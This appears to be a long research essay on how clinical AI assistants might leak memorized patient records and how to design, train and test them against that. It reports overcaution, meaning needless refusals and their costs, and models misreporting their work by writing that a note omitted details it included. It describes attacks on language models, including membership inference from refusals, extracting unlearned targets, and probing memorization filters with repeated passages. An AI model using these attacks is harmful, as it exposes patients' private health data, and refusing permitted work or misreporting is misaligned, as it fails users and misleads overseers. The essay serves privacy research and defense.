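A request that follows the layout of the training notes, like the appointment prompts that Ronaghi and colleagues used, could lead the model to reproduce text it has memorized. They tested prompts about specific patients but not requests for fictional ones, so the size of the risk there is unknown.

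When Tonekaboni and colleagues had EHRMamba2 generate coded records without giving it any patient details, it produced codes about as often as they appeared in the training data, except for rare codes, which it produced less often. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests a sample record may lean toward common conditions. But lecturers often want an unusual case, and asking for one pushes the model toward the patients who are easiest to recognize.

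For these requests the assistant should generalize, replacing details of one patient with statements that are true of many. It should do this for every sample, because it can't tell which drafts came from real records. The safest approach is to choose the lesson first, then build a patient around it from textbook descriptions. If the assistant has already written a detailed draft, it can revise it line by line.

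### One case, line by line

Suppose a lecturer asks for a case about a skin infection that ordinary antibiotics don't cure. The model drafts a note about a *Mycobacterium marinum* infection. This relative of the tuberculosis bacterium lives in water and enters the body through cuts. The patient, doctor and town in the table are invented.

| Draft | Generalized version | Clinical meaning lost |
|---|---|---|
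| Seen on February 12, 2024, by Dr. Anand Pruitt at the Port Ellery clinic | Seen at a primary care clinic | The season |
| 47-year-old woman who fishes for lobster | An adult who handles fish and shellfish at work | Age and sex, which can affect the choice of drug |
| Cut her right index finger on a trap on January 3; a lump appeared 19 days later | A lump appeared two to four weeks after a small cut on the hand | The exact delay |
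| Three more lumps on the forearm after ten days of cephalexin | More lumps spread up the arm despite a common antibiotic for skin infections | Which drug failed, and how long she took it |
| Takes adalimumab for ankylosing spondylitis | Takes a TNF blocker for arthritis | The particular drug and type of arthritis |
| Donated a kidney to her twin in 2016; eGFR (estimated kidney function) is 52 | Has moderately reduced kidney function | The cause, and the number needed to adjust a dose |
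| Biopsy cultured at 30°C grew *M. marinum* after 16 days | Biopsy cultured at 30°C grew *M. marinum* within a few weeks | Almost nothing |

Some details must stay specific. TNF blockers suppress part of the immune system that helps control tuberculosis and related infections, so students would miss an important clue if the revised case mentioned only "a long-term medication". The temperature should stay too, because it is a laboratory setting that reveals nothing about the patient, and the bacterium may not grow at the higher temperature laboratories use for most cultures.

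The assistant may have to leave out details that look like boilerplate. Ronaghi and colleagues classify a line giving the date of the last review and the doctor's name as template text, which makes sense when measuring how much medical information a model has revealed. But in a supposedly fictional note, the same line could point to a real clinic.

Making each line vaguer may still leave a recognizable combination. Suppose that 1 in 500 adults in a region handle fish at work, 1 in 200 take a TNF blocker, and 1 in 20 have reduced kidney function. If these traits are unrelated, a region with a million adults has about ten people with the first two:

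1,000,000 × 1/500 × 1/200 = 10

Adding reduced kidney function lowers the expected number to 0.5. The infection is rare, so someone who knew the real patient could probably recognize her from the generalized version.

The assistant can fix this by replacing the fishing with another typical cause of *M. marinum* infection, such as cleaning a home aquarium, and leaving out the kidney problem unless the lesson is about dosing. The case then teaches the same lesson but no longer matches the woman in the draft.

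Replacing details can introduce medical errors. If the assistant changed a patient's age to 78, for example, a lecturer using the case would have to check whether the treatment still made sense. The assistant should label the case as fictional so that nobody later cites it as evidence. When a user needs exact values, as a programmer testing hospital software might, obvious fakes like "Dr. Test Example" and a birth date of January 1, 1900, work better than realistic ones.

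### Five requests

**A stranger asks about a named person.** A man enters Ms. Keller's name, birth date, doctor and last visit date, then asks whether she has HIV. All these details could be on an appointment reminder, so knowing them doesn't give him a right to the answer. The assistant could reply:

> I can't help with questions about another person's private health. If you think you may have been exposed to HIV, I'd urge you to contact a clinic or emergency department right away, because preventive medication has to start within 72 hours.

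The second sentence is there because he may be asking out of fear for his own health, and the assistant can help with that without saying anything about her. The assistant should use the same wording for any private person, because differences between refusals could reveal something.

**A clinician has the chart open.** A doctor wants to prescribe metformin, a diabetes drug, to Ms. Keller and asks whether anything in her chart affects the decision. The hospital's software has already checked that the doctor may see the chart, so the assistant should be direct:

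> Her medication list includes dolutegravir for HIV, which raises metformin levels, so you may need to limit the metformin dose. I don't see a kidney function result from the past year, so I suggest checking that before prescribing.

The assistant shouldn't generalize here, because an answer like "some of her medications may interact" would force the doctor to search the chart. If the chart didn't include an HIV diagnosis, the assistant shouldn't reveal one, even if the model had memorized it from an older note. The assistant could say that the chart contains no HIV test and give the same screening advice it would give for any adult. A user who only claims to be her doctor should have to open the chart first.

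**A patient asks about their own results.** A man pastes in a blood test and asks what his potassium level means. He has supplied the result, so the assistant can discuss it in full:

> Your potassium is 5.9, above your lab's range of 3.5 to 5.1. A level this high can disturb the heartbeat, although damaged blood cells in the sample can also cause a false reading. It's important to call your clinic today about repeating the test. If you have chest pain, palpitations or new muscle weakness, you need emergency care.

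This reply explains possible causes without diagnosing him. OpenAI gives a similar example about dizziness, in which the model should describe common causes of feeling faint on standing up without telling the user that they have a particular condition. If the man instead asked what last spring's test had shown, without providing the result or giving the assistant access to it, the assistant should say that it can't see the result and suggest checking his patient portal. He has a right to know, but the assistant can't confirm who he is, and any number it gave might be invented.

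**A disease is known only from a few case reports.** A doctor asks whether women with a very rare disease have had successful pregnancies. A general statement about "patients with this disease" would hide the fact that it rested on one or two people, so the assistant should cite the reports. With two invented reports, the reply might be:

> I found two published reports of pregnancy with this disease and have linked both. Each woman continued her usual treatment and delivered a healthy baby before 36 weeks. Two cases aren't enough to estimate your patient's risk of early delivery.

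Medical journals usually require a patient's consent before publishing a report that could identify them. That consent doesn't extend to other facts in the patient's hospital notes, so the assistant should stick to what the report contains. It should also decline to say whether the patient is a particular person, such as the user's neighbor. If the assistant can't search for the reports, it can describe the disease generally and suggest search terms, without giving details of individual patients from memory.

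**The record is missing in an emergency.** Ms. Keller arrives at a hospital unconscious, and a doctor who can't open her record asks whether she is allergic to penicillin. The assistant could reply:

> I don't have her record, so I'd treat her allergies and medications as unknown. I'd have someone check for a medical ID, call her family and pharmacy, and search the regional record exchange. If you tell me what you're treating, I'll compare the options.

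This case is the hardest for the source rule, because a correctly recalled allergy could save her life. But the doctor can't tell whether her notes were in the training data. Suppose they weren't, and 10% of patients have a recorded penicillin allergy. If the model said she was allergic, it would be right about 10% of the time, no better than a guess, and acting on its answer could mean giving her a less effective drug. An answer of "no known allergies" would be even more dangerous, and the phrase appears in so many notes that a model could write it about almost anyone.

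OpenAI's 2025 rules lead to much the same result for a different reason. Protecting privacy and trying to prevent imminent harm are both root rules, and OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. For Ms. Keller, inaction should mean withholding the unverified allergy, while the assistant still helps with her treatment. The hospital can better help patients like her by connecting the assistant to a regional record exchange, where the doctor can check when an allergy was recorded and how severe it was.

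### The harm of too much caution

OpenAI's 2025 examples count it as a violation to refuse to give the mayor's office number, list real estate agents or reformat the alumni directory. By that standard, a medical assistant shouldn't decline every request that names a patient, even though doing so would avoid most of these decisions. The examples don't measure how often medical assistants refuse needlessly or what happens to patients when they do.

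Some evidence suggests that removing too much text from clinical notes, a related kind of caution, can cause harm. In the physician review by Aghakasiri and colleagues, most of the sampled errors from one de-identification tool had a high clinical impact. An assistant that leaves out too much could do similar harm, and a missing drug or test result is harder to notice than a refusal.

As a rough illustration, suppose a practice requests 10,000 letters a year, and one of them would contain a recalled diagnosis. Declining them all would prevent that disclosure, but if staff needed five minutes to write each letter themselves, they would spend about 833 hours a year. Now suppose the assistant followed the source rule instead and needlessly dropped a detail from 1% of the letters. If each took a minute to fix, staff would spend less than two hours on corrections. The rule might miss the recalled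 diagnosis, but even if it had only a small chance of catching it, it would take far less work than declining every letter.

Caution would also hurt some people more than others. A developer worried about sensitive diagnoses might make the assistant decline any personal question that mentions HIV, abortion or mental illness. The people most likely to ask such questions are those who have the condition or need the care. For example, a woman who takes dolutegravir for HIV might ask whether she can also take an antacid. She needs to know that some antacids block the drug's absorption unless she takes them several hours apart, and the answer reveals no personal details beyond those she typed.

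## Can a refusal reveal that a patient's record was in the training data?

If an assistant refuses only when it detects that it is recalling a patient's record, the refusal can reveal that the record was in its training data. Someone who gets ordinary replies about other people but a refusal about Ms. Keller can guess that the model trained on her notes. Working out whether a person's record was in the training data is called membership inference.

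How much a patient's presence in the training data reveals depends on whose records the developer used. In Ntumba's news article for Imperial College London, the computer scientist Ben Glocker explains that it may reveal little if a model learned from a broad population, but a lot if everyone in the data had the same disease. If all the notes came from one HIV clinic, learning that Ms. Keller's were among them would reveal her diagnosis, even if the model wrote nothing about her.

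### Membership inference from a model's confidence

Most membership inference relies on the model's confidence. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than similar new text, so an attacker who has part of a patient's note can check how well the model predicts it.

An early study found that language models trained on clinical text leaked only a little about which text was in their training data. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, trained BERT, a smaller version of it and GPT-2 on hospital notes. Their simplest attack labeled a snippet as training data if the model's error on it was below the average for the training set. They measured leakage as the share of training snippets an attack flagged minus the share of other snippets flagged. The highest figure for single snippets was about 7 percentage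 points, for GPT-2, from an attack that needed access to the model's internals. Leakage rose when they combined all of a patient's snippets and tended to be higher for patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses.

A 7-point gap between how often an attack flags training snippets and how often it flags others can mean very different things for a patient. If the attack flags 57% of training snippets and 50% of others, a flag raises a 1% chance that a snippet was in the training data to only 1.1%. If it flags 7% of training snippets and no others, every flag is correct.

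In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack could identify the training data of Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data and 10,000 others. The attack's AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it found 1.46% of the training pairs. Rewording the pairs made almost no difference, so an attacker wouldn't need the exact text.

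These figures are averages over whole datasets. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) measured the risk to each patient separately. The attacks failed for a large share of the data but linked some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty, according to the Technical University of Munich's news release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026).

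The researchers attacked models trained on seven medical datasets, including one of 21,799 electrocardiograms and another of 377,110 chest X-rays. Knolle explains in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that the attack compares the target model's confidence about a patient's data with that of a model trained without that data. Patients from underrepresented groups were more likely to be among the most exposed, and larger models put more patients at high risk.

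Knolle and colleagues tested diagnostic models, which sort data into categories such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", so the near-certain cases don't yet show how much a medical assistant that writes text exposes patients. Knolle told Physics World that generative models are the next subject of study.

The attack is also hard to carry out. According to TUM, it requires access to the model, the patient's data, and computers running comparison models trained on the same type of data. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records also shifts a model's predictions for that patient's later records, which the model has never seen. An attacker might therefore be able to use a recent test result instead of the one in the training data.

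### What one refusal reveals

An assistant that refuses selectively removes most of these obstacles, because the attacker needs only a name and a question. Suppose the assistant declines questions about 90% of patients in its training data and 5% of other people. Someone who starts with a 1% suspicion that Ms. Keller's notes were in the data can update it as follows:

odds after a refusal = odds before × (refusal rate for patients in the data ÷ refusal rate for others)

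The refusal multiplies the odds that Ms. Keller's record is in the data by 90/5, or 18, which raises the probability from 1% to about 15%. Among 10,000 people like her, 100 are in the data, and 90 of them get a refusal. Of the 9,900 who are not in the data, 495 also get a refusal, so only 90 of the 585 people who get one are in the data.

An ordinary reply also lowers the probability that the patient's record was in the training data, from 1% to about 0.1%. An attacker may start with a probability higher than 1%. If a fifth of the patients at Ms. Keller's practice were in the training data, one refusal would raise the probability from 20% to 82%.

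A refusal reveals more when the assistant is better at detecting recall. In the next table, the refusal rate stays at 90% for patients in the training data, and the person asking initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the patient's record was in the data.

| Refusal rate for everyone else | Suspicion after one refusal |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 65% |

Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would spare many users a needless refusal, but it would also make each remaining refusal much stronger evidence that the patient's record was in the training data.

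Differential privacy can limit this effect. When δ is negligible, it caps the ratio at e^ε, which is about 7 for ε = 2. The cap applies only if the decision to refuse comes from the privately trained model alone. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that private training doesn't cover a filter that looks up the training text directly.

### Finding the names a model refuses

An attacker can start without a particular patient in mind. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) searched for names that a model had learned not to answer questions about. They used unlearning methods that train a model to decline questions about chosen people or companies, as a hospital might do after a patient asked it to remove her data.

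Their attack works as follows:

1. Collect names and question patterns from text the model still answers questions about.
2. Combine them into questions and score each reply by how much it resembles a refusal.
3. Spend more questions on the names and patterns that look most suspicious.
4. Ask the leading candidates the same set of questions and compare their refusal rates.

The attack found the right target in every test with a single target, across three models, three unlearning methods and three datasets. In one dataset, it picked the right name out of 223 using 5,000 questions. It then reconstructed 86% to 95% of the questions the model had learned to refuse, depending on the dataset, although many of its other guesses were wrong.

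The attack could identify what models had been made to forget even when they no longer gave the answers. On one dataset, one unlearning method left no measurable overlap between the models' replies and the forgotten answers, yet the attack recovered 96% of the forgotten questions. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. An unusual refusal to answer a question that mentions both would reveal the connection.

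These models had unlearned only one or two targets, and the attacker's list already included them. An assistant that declined whenever it detected recall might refuse questions about thousands of patients, which would make each patient stand out less. But an attacker who cares only about Ms. Keller needs no list, because they could ask the same questions about her and a few invented people, then compare the replies.

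### Wording that gives the answer away

A refusal can also reveal something through its wording, as these replies to a question about Ms. Keller's HIV status show.

| Reply | What the user could infer |
|---|---|
| "I can't share her HIV status." | The assistant knows her status, and she may well be positive |
| "Her records are confidential." | There are records about her |
| "I have no information about her." | Little by itself, but if the assistant uses this reply only when it is true, any other reply suggests that it does have information |
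| "I can't help with questions about another person's private health." | Nothing, if the assistant gives this reply about every private person |

US rules on addiction treatment records make the same distinction. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards*, a page from the continuously updated online federal regulations, a treatment program's answer must not reveal that a named person has had treatment for a substance use disorder. Staff may give the person asking a copy of the rules and explain that the rules restrict the release of such records in general, but they may not say that the rules restrict the release of the named person's records, because that would confirm that those records exist.

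The rules also let a general hospital acknowledge that someone is a patient there if this doesn't reveal a substance use disorder. But a facility known only for addiction treatment needs the patient's written consent or a court order to do so, because being a patient there reveals the diagnosis. By the same reasoning, an assistant trained on records from a single HIV clinic has more reason to hide whether someone's record was in its training data than one trained on records from a whole country.

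Randomly varying the wording of refusals is unlikely to help. Au and colleagues expect their attack to still work, because it compares the meaning of replies as well as their wording and combines evidence from many questions.

### Neither confirming nor denying

Public authorities face a similar problem when someone asks whether they hold a file on a named person. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, describes a reply that neither confirms nor denies that the authority holds the information. This reply works only if the authority also gives it when there is no file. If the police replied "we hold nothing" whenever that was true, "we can neither confirm nor deny" would reveal that they had a file. *When to refuse to confirm or deny*, from the Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner, therefore tells authorities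 to use the reply for every request for that type of information, whether or not they hold any.

Database researchers have worked out a stricter version of this rule. Suppose a user has already learned from a database that three patients made 15 visits in total, and now asks for the highest number of visits by any one patient. The database refuses to answer only if the true answer would reveal an individual's count. If the highest number is 5, all three patients must have made exactly 5 visits, so the database refuses. No other answer would reveal how many visits any particular patient made, so the user can infer from the refusal that the answer is 5.

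The database can avoid this by refusing the question regardless of the true counts, because one possible answer would be revealing. A user could predict that refusal from the question and the earlier answer, so the user learns nothing from it. UT Austin's lecture slides *Query Auditing* call this simulatable auditing and note that such refusals provably don't leak the actual data values.

A refusal leaves the odds that a patient's record was in the training data unchanged only if the medical assistant refuses at the same rate for patients in the data and for everyone else. The surest way to keep the rates equal is to base the decision on the request and any chart or publication the assistant is allowed to use, never on what the model remembers. The wording, length and speed of the reply shouldn't depend on what the model remembers either, because an extra two seconds spent checking for recalled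 details could reveal as much as a refusal.

Instructing the model to treat everyone alike may not be enough, since its memory of Ms. Keller could still make it slightly more likely to decline. A developer could instead have a separate model, never trained on patient notes, decide whether to decline, and replace her name with "Person A" before that model reads the request. Au and colleagues call the broader goal behavioral indistinguishability: nobody can tell from a model's outputs which questions it has learned to avoid. They leave building and testing such a defense to future work.

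### The cost of declining for everyone

In the example with 10,000 people, the selective assistant refused questions about 585 of them. An assistant that follows the rule would refuse questions about all 10,000, which adds 9,415 refusals.

The user would lose very little from most of those refusals, because the assistant already can't answer such questions from memory under the source rule. The assistant can still offer general medical help, as in the reply to the man who asked about Ms. Keller's HIV status.

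Extending the refusals to every request that names a patient would block routine work such as writing letters, and it wouldn't guarantee secrecy. Au and colleagues warn that broad refusal makes a model less useful and may still leave a detectable boundary around the affected topics.

Some people would also lose an answer they have good reason to want. A patient might ask the assistant whether it was trained on her notes. The assistant can't verify who she is, so it should give her the same reply as anyone else and refer her to the hospital's privacy office, which can check her identity and its own records.

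### Whether silent rewording avoids the problem

An assistant could avoid visible refusals by quietly replacing "your HIV medication" with "your medication". The receptionist would get a usable letter and might never notice the change. But someone could still detect it if the assistant makes the change only for patients it remembers.

Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a filter like MemFree, which silently replaces tokens that match the training text, can reveal what that text contains. The attacker repeats a guessed passage many times in the prompt, then stops just before the end of the last copy. A capable model would normally complete the copy. If it writes something else, the filter probably replaced the matching tokens, which means the guessed passage is in the training text.

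In a simulation, the researchers added 1,000 private keys (long secret codes for logging in to computers) to the filter's index. The model had never trained on these keys, yet the attack recovered about 90% of them through the filter's behavior, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The researchers also attacked GitHub Copilot, a widely used product. They checked which public code its filter blocked and estimated from this that Copilot's training data ended in October 2021.

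Someone could try a simpler version on a medical assistant by entering "Ms. Keller takes HIV medication" several times and asking for a letter that mentions it. If the assistant left HIV out of her letter but included it in one for an invented patient, that would suggest that it remembers her. Letting the assistant repeat anything the user has typed would prevent this test from working, because both letters would then mention HIV.

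That exception doesn't help when the user leaves HIV out of the prompt. If the assistant rewrites only the drafts that contain recalled details, Ms. Keller's letter may be vaguer than other patients' letters, and an attacker could compare them. As with refusals, a single letter can be informative. If a telltale phrase appeared in 90% of letters to patients whose records were in the training data and 5% of letters to other patients, seeing it once would raise the attacker's estimate that her record was in the data from 1% to 15%.

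Silent rewording therefore needs the same rule as refusal. The assistant should write every letter using only the details in the request and any open chart, whether or not it remembers the patient. A model that never trained on patient notes could write the final version from those details alone, without seeing the first draft. The letters would lose some local knowledge that the main model had learned from the hospital's notes. The assistant could also add the same message to every draft, telling the receptionist that the letter includes only patient details from the request or the open chart. The receptionist would know to check for anything missing, and the message would reveal nothing about Ms. Keller.

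## Can this behaviour be trained, and how would one test it?

A model would have to follow the source rule even when a memorized diagnosis is the most likely next word. Researchers have trained models to reword memorized text instead of copying it, and to decline questions about specific people. Neither habit would be enough to protect Ms. Keller, but the experiments suggest what similar training for a medical assistant would need.

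### Learning to prefer a paraphrase

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained models to move away from text they had memorized. ParaPO is short for paraphrase preference optimization, and it works as follows:

1. Give the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and let it write the next 32.
2. Compare the output with the real text and keep the 16,000 passages with the closest match.
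3. Have a larger model rewrite each passage in different words with the same meaning.
4. Pair each paraphrase with its original, marking the paraphrase as preferred and the original as rejected.
5. Train the model on these pairs, so that the paraphrase becomes more likely relative to the original.

For an original x and a paraphrase y, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(x)/π₀(x))])

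Here π is the probability from the model in training, and π₀ is the probability from a copy saved before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The two models start out identical, so the part in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the paraphrase twice as likely and the original 1,000 times less likely would cut the loss to 0.38.

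The effect extended beyond the 16,000 passages to documents that the researchers had not used for training. In those documents, the probability fell most for text that the original model had predicted best.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns give the percentage of passages where the model's continuation overlapped with the original by more than half. The third gives the percentage of 11-grams (runs of 11 words or word pieces) in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also appear in a large text collection. The last gives the percentage of famous texts that the model could quote on request.

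| Training | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning the books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO on memorized passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Unlearning stopped the model from copying the books but had little effect elsewhere. ParaPO reduced copying in all three tests, although its training pairs included none of the test passages. It worked much less well when trained on random passages instead of memorized ones, so a hospital using this approach would first have to find out what its model had memorized.

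ParaPO also nearly eliminated quotation that users had asked for, and scores for knowledge, math and reasoning fell by about 3 to 5 points. To preserve requested quotations, Chen and colleagues added an instruction to each training pair, preferring the paraphrase when the instruction was "Copying: No" and the original when it was "Copying: Yes". They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities.

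This version was tested on Tulu 3 8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1. With copying allowed, the model could quote 27.5% of the famous texts, almost the same as the 28.0% before training. With copying forbidden, the rate for web passages fell from 19.9% to 7.6%. Telling the original model not to copy reduced it only to 16.0%. But forbidding copying also lowered the trained model's score for following instructions from 32.8 to 23.9, which made the assistant less useful.

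### From paraphrases to patient details

ParaPO as published would not protect Ms. Keller because, like BloomScrub, it changes the wording but not the facts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't target facts that a model repeats in new words. ParaPO also barely changed how often five-word runs matched existing text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model departs from a memorized passage only after copying a fair amount of it, which would be too late to protect a one-word diagnosis.

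Preference training for a medical assistant would need preferred texts that leave out the private fact, such as "your medication" in place of "your HIV medication". *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* used similar training, in which the preferred texts had placeholders instead of identifiers. The researchers sampled 32 continuations of each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model, and preference training cut the number of correct names from 226 to 14.

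The looser count, which accepted any name in the dataset, fell from 5,469 to 18. The model had apparently learned to avoid names in general. That would be a nuisance in a letter, where the assistant has to write the name the receptionist typed.

Reversed pairs could solve this problem. The preferred reply would use the patient's HIV status if the request or the open chart mentions it, and leave it out otherwise. The model would then learn to look for a source in its input, without anyone having to switch a setting between "Yes" and "No".

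### Learning to decline questions about chosen people

*Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at refusal training that used celebrities. The researchers wrote 20 questions about each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages. They picked 466 people about whom Llama 3 8B could recall a lot and trained it to protect a tenth of them. The training answers for that tenth were refusals such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]." The researchers made extra examples by taking a question about one person and substituting another person's name.

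The next table compares versions of this training. The first score is the percentage drop in the model's accuracy on protected people, and the second is the percentage of its original accuracy that remained for everyone else.

| Training | Protection | Accuracy kept for others |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that name the person, with no training on other people | 100 | 0.06 |
| "I don't know" answers, staying close to the original model on other people | 96.2 | 52.0 |
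| Refusals that name the person, staying close to the original model on other people | 93.7 | 67.8 |
| Refusals that name the person, training on correct answers about other people | 81.1 | 76.3 |

Without examples about other people, the model stopped answering questions about anyone. Naming the person in the refusal helped it tell the groups apart, but every version either left some facts exposed or failed to answer many legitimate questions.

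In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training favors those that earn a higher reward. They first fine-tuned the model to refuse questions about a target such as Stephen King, then rewarded it for refusing those questions and for answering matching ones about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling. This cut the model's score for revealing the target's facts from 76.9 to 27.7, but its score for related knowledge it should keep also fell, from 87.6 to 73.7.

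When Zhang and colleagues replaced the matching questions with questions about an unrelated target, the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep fell sharply, to 23.6. *ASRU* (2026), which presents a method for models that handle images and text, found that steering the model's activations alone caused needless refusals, so it uses similar near-miss questions.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such refusals. Harmful training examples also contain harmless wording, and a model can learn to refuse whenever it sees that wording. If every training example about HIV ended in a refusal, a medical assistant might also refuse to say whether an antacid interferes with an HIV drug.

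An average rate of needless refusals can hide higher rates on some topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a test with 4,000 answers to questions close to topics a model had unlearned. Overall, 4.2% of the answers were refusals or garbled repetitions of refusal words, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. A medical test should therefore report needless refusals separately for HIV, abortion and mental illness.

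The receptionist's request for a follow-up letter is also less direct than the prompts used in this training, because it isn't a question about a diagnosis. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes training on fill-in-the-blank prompts and questions about the forgotten content, then relying on reinforcement learning to cover paraphrases and indirect references.

Models that reason in writing before they answer also need attention, because their reasoning could reveal the diagnosis. In *R-TOFU* (2025), a model trained to reason its way to "I don't know" scored better overall (0.60) than one trained to refuse flatly within its reasoning (0.48). A medical assistant could reason briefly and truthfully that neither the request nor the chart mentions a diagnosis.

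Training a model to reword or refuse changes what it tends to write but leaves the memorized data in its weights.

Liu et al. and Zhang et al. tested new questions about the same people they had trained the model to protect, so their results don't show whether a model would protect other patients. A hospital can't solve this by training the model to protect a list of every patient in its notes, because the refusals would reveal who is on the list.

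### What models leak without an attack

A test also has to separate what a model can reveal from what it reveals in ordinary use. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured both in three open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They searched each model's full, public training data for matches to its outputs.

The attack prompted a model with the first 50 tokens of a training document. The other tests used an ordinary sentence that did not appear in the training data, a single common word or no prompt. The table shows how often the output contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. The ranges cover four combinations of model and data.

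| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence on a topic close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than the attack did, but sampling each prompt only once understates the risk from prompts that people use repeatedly. With ten outputs per prompt, between 10.7% and 16.2% of the sentences on related topics produced a long match at least once.

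Barmina and colleagues summarize the comparison in a propensity score:

propensity = ordinary rate / (ordinary rate + attack rate)

A score of 0.5 means the model copies as often without an attack as with one. The 32-billion-weight model, OLMo 3, copied in 41.4% of outputs with no prompt and about 9.0% under attack, so its score was 41.4/50.4, or 0.82. Its score for everyday sentences was far below 0.5, so the result depends heavily on the prompt. The score also does not reflect absolute rates, so a model that leaks 1% of the time in both settings scores the same as one that leaks 50% of the time in both.

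Most of what the models copied without a prompt was harmless, such as software licenses, computer code and page templates, but some of it wasn't boilerplate. For one model, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained a long passage that appeared only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% of outputs under attack.

A request for a letter may lead the model to copy training text about as often as an ordinary sentence does. A request for "a sample discharge note" gives the model little context, so the rate may be closer to that for an empty prompt. This is a guess, because Barmina and colleagues tested models without chat training and counted only exact or nearly exact copying. They warn that chat training could raise or lower the rates.

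### Two tests of discretion

Two medical studies tested how discreetly models handle private information from the prompt in realistic tasks. They did not test recall of training data.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 81 requests that invited a breach of privacy law. The scenarios included sharing more than the recipient needed, emailing the wrong person and posting patient information on social media. On average, the models complied with 86.46% of the requests, and with 66.75% when they were also instructed to follow privacy law.

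The researchers also told the models to write only the text, with no comments, which might have discouraged warnings. Removing that instruction lowered the failure rate only to 84.00%. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with physicians on 93% of a sample. The researchers then disguised the requests, for example by adding kind motives or a reminder about confidentiality. Claude Sonnet 4 failed least often among the models tested this way, but still failed in 72.84% of scenarios. All 15 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current models may do better.

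*Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (Chim, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) examines how six models available in late 2024 handled a more routine task, turning transcripts of medical visits into clinical notes. The researchers made 420 transcripts by adding invented details about someone other than the patient, such as a friend's anxiety or a colleague's politics. These details were irrelevant to the patient's care, so they did not belong in the note.

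Without a privacy instruction, between 7% and 36% of notes included the details, depending on the model and the note format. Telling the model to include only information relevant to the patient's care lowered the average from about 24% to about 14%, though rates still ranged from 2% to 33%. The software used to detect leaks caught an estimated 84% of them, and 86% of a sample of its positive findings were correct.

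When Chim and colleagues asked the models directly whether such information belonged in a patient's record, each gave the right answer at least 83% of the time, but the models still included it in some of the notes they wrote. In a few notes, they even named a colleague and mentioned her mental health problems while writing that the note left these details out.

Asking the model, in a second pass, to edit its note to include only information relevant to the patient's care reduced leakage to between 2% and 6%. The vaguer instruction to "preserve privacy" worked much less well, and one model's notes leaked more than they had with no privacy instruction. The specific edit also removed some useful content. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of facts from the reference note that appeared in the model's note fell from 82% to 69%.

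### An experiment with invented patients

The researchers in both studies knew what private information to look for because they had written it into the prompts. An experiment on recall could instead put invented facts into the training data, as with canaries. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) describes leakage tests that used only invented people, so such an experiment needn't put real patients at risk.

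Suppose researchers invent 12,000 patients and divide them at random:

| | Used to train responses | Held back for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Notes planted in the training data | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| No notes in the training data | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Give each patient a name, appointment details and a sensitive fact chosen at random.
2. Write several notes for each planted patient, mix them with other clinical notes, and continue pretraining a model on the mixture.
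3. Check that the model recalls the planted facts. If it doesn't, finding no leaks later would say nothing about the response training.
4. Train the model to reply using only the request and any attached chart. In some examples, attach a chart that contains the sensitive fact and prefer a reply that uses it.
5. Send the same requests about every held-back patient, including letters, direct questions, questions with a chart attached, and the opening lines of a note as an attack.

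Response training should include patients without planted notes, because otherwise the model could learn to decline only when it recognizes a name. The researchers could also run the same test on a probe-triggered correction to see which method protects more patients for the same loss of usefulness.

The main measure is how often a reply reveals the sensitive fact, in any wording, when neither the request nor the chart contains it. Patients without planted notes are also assigned a random fact, so matches for them show how often the model guesses correctly by chance. The researchers should also count needless refusals of requests the model could fulfil from the prompt alone, such as writing a letter or answering a question about an attached chart.

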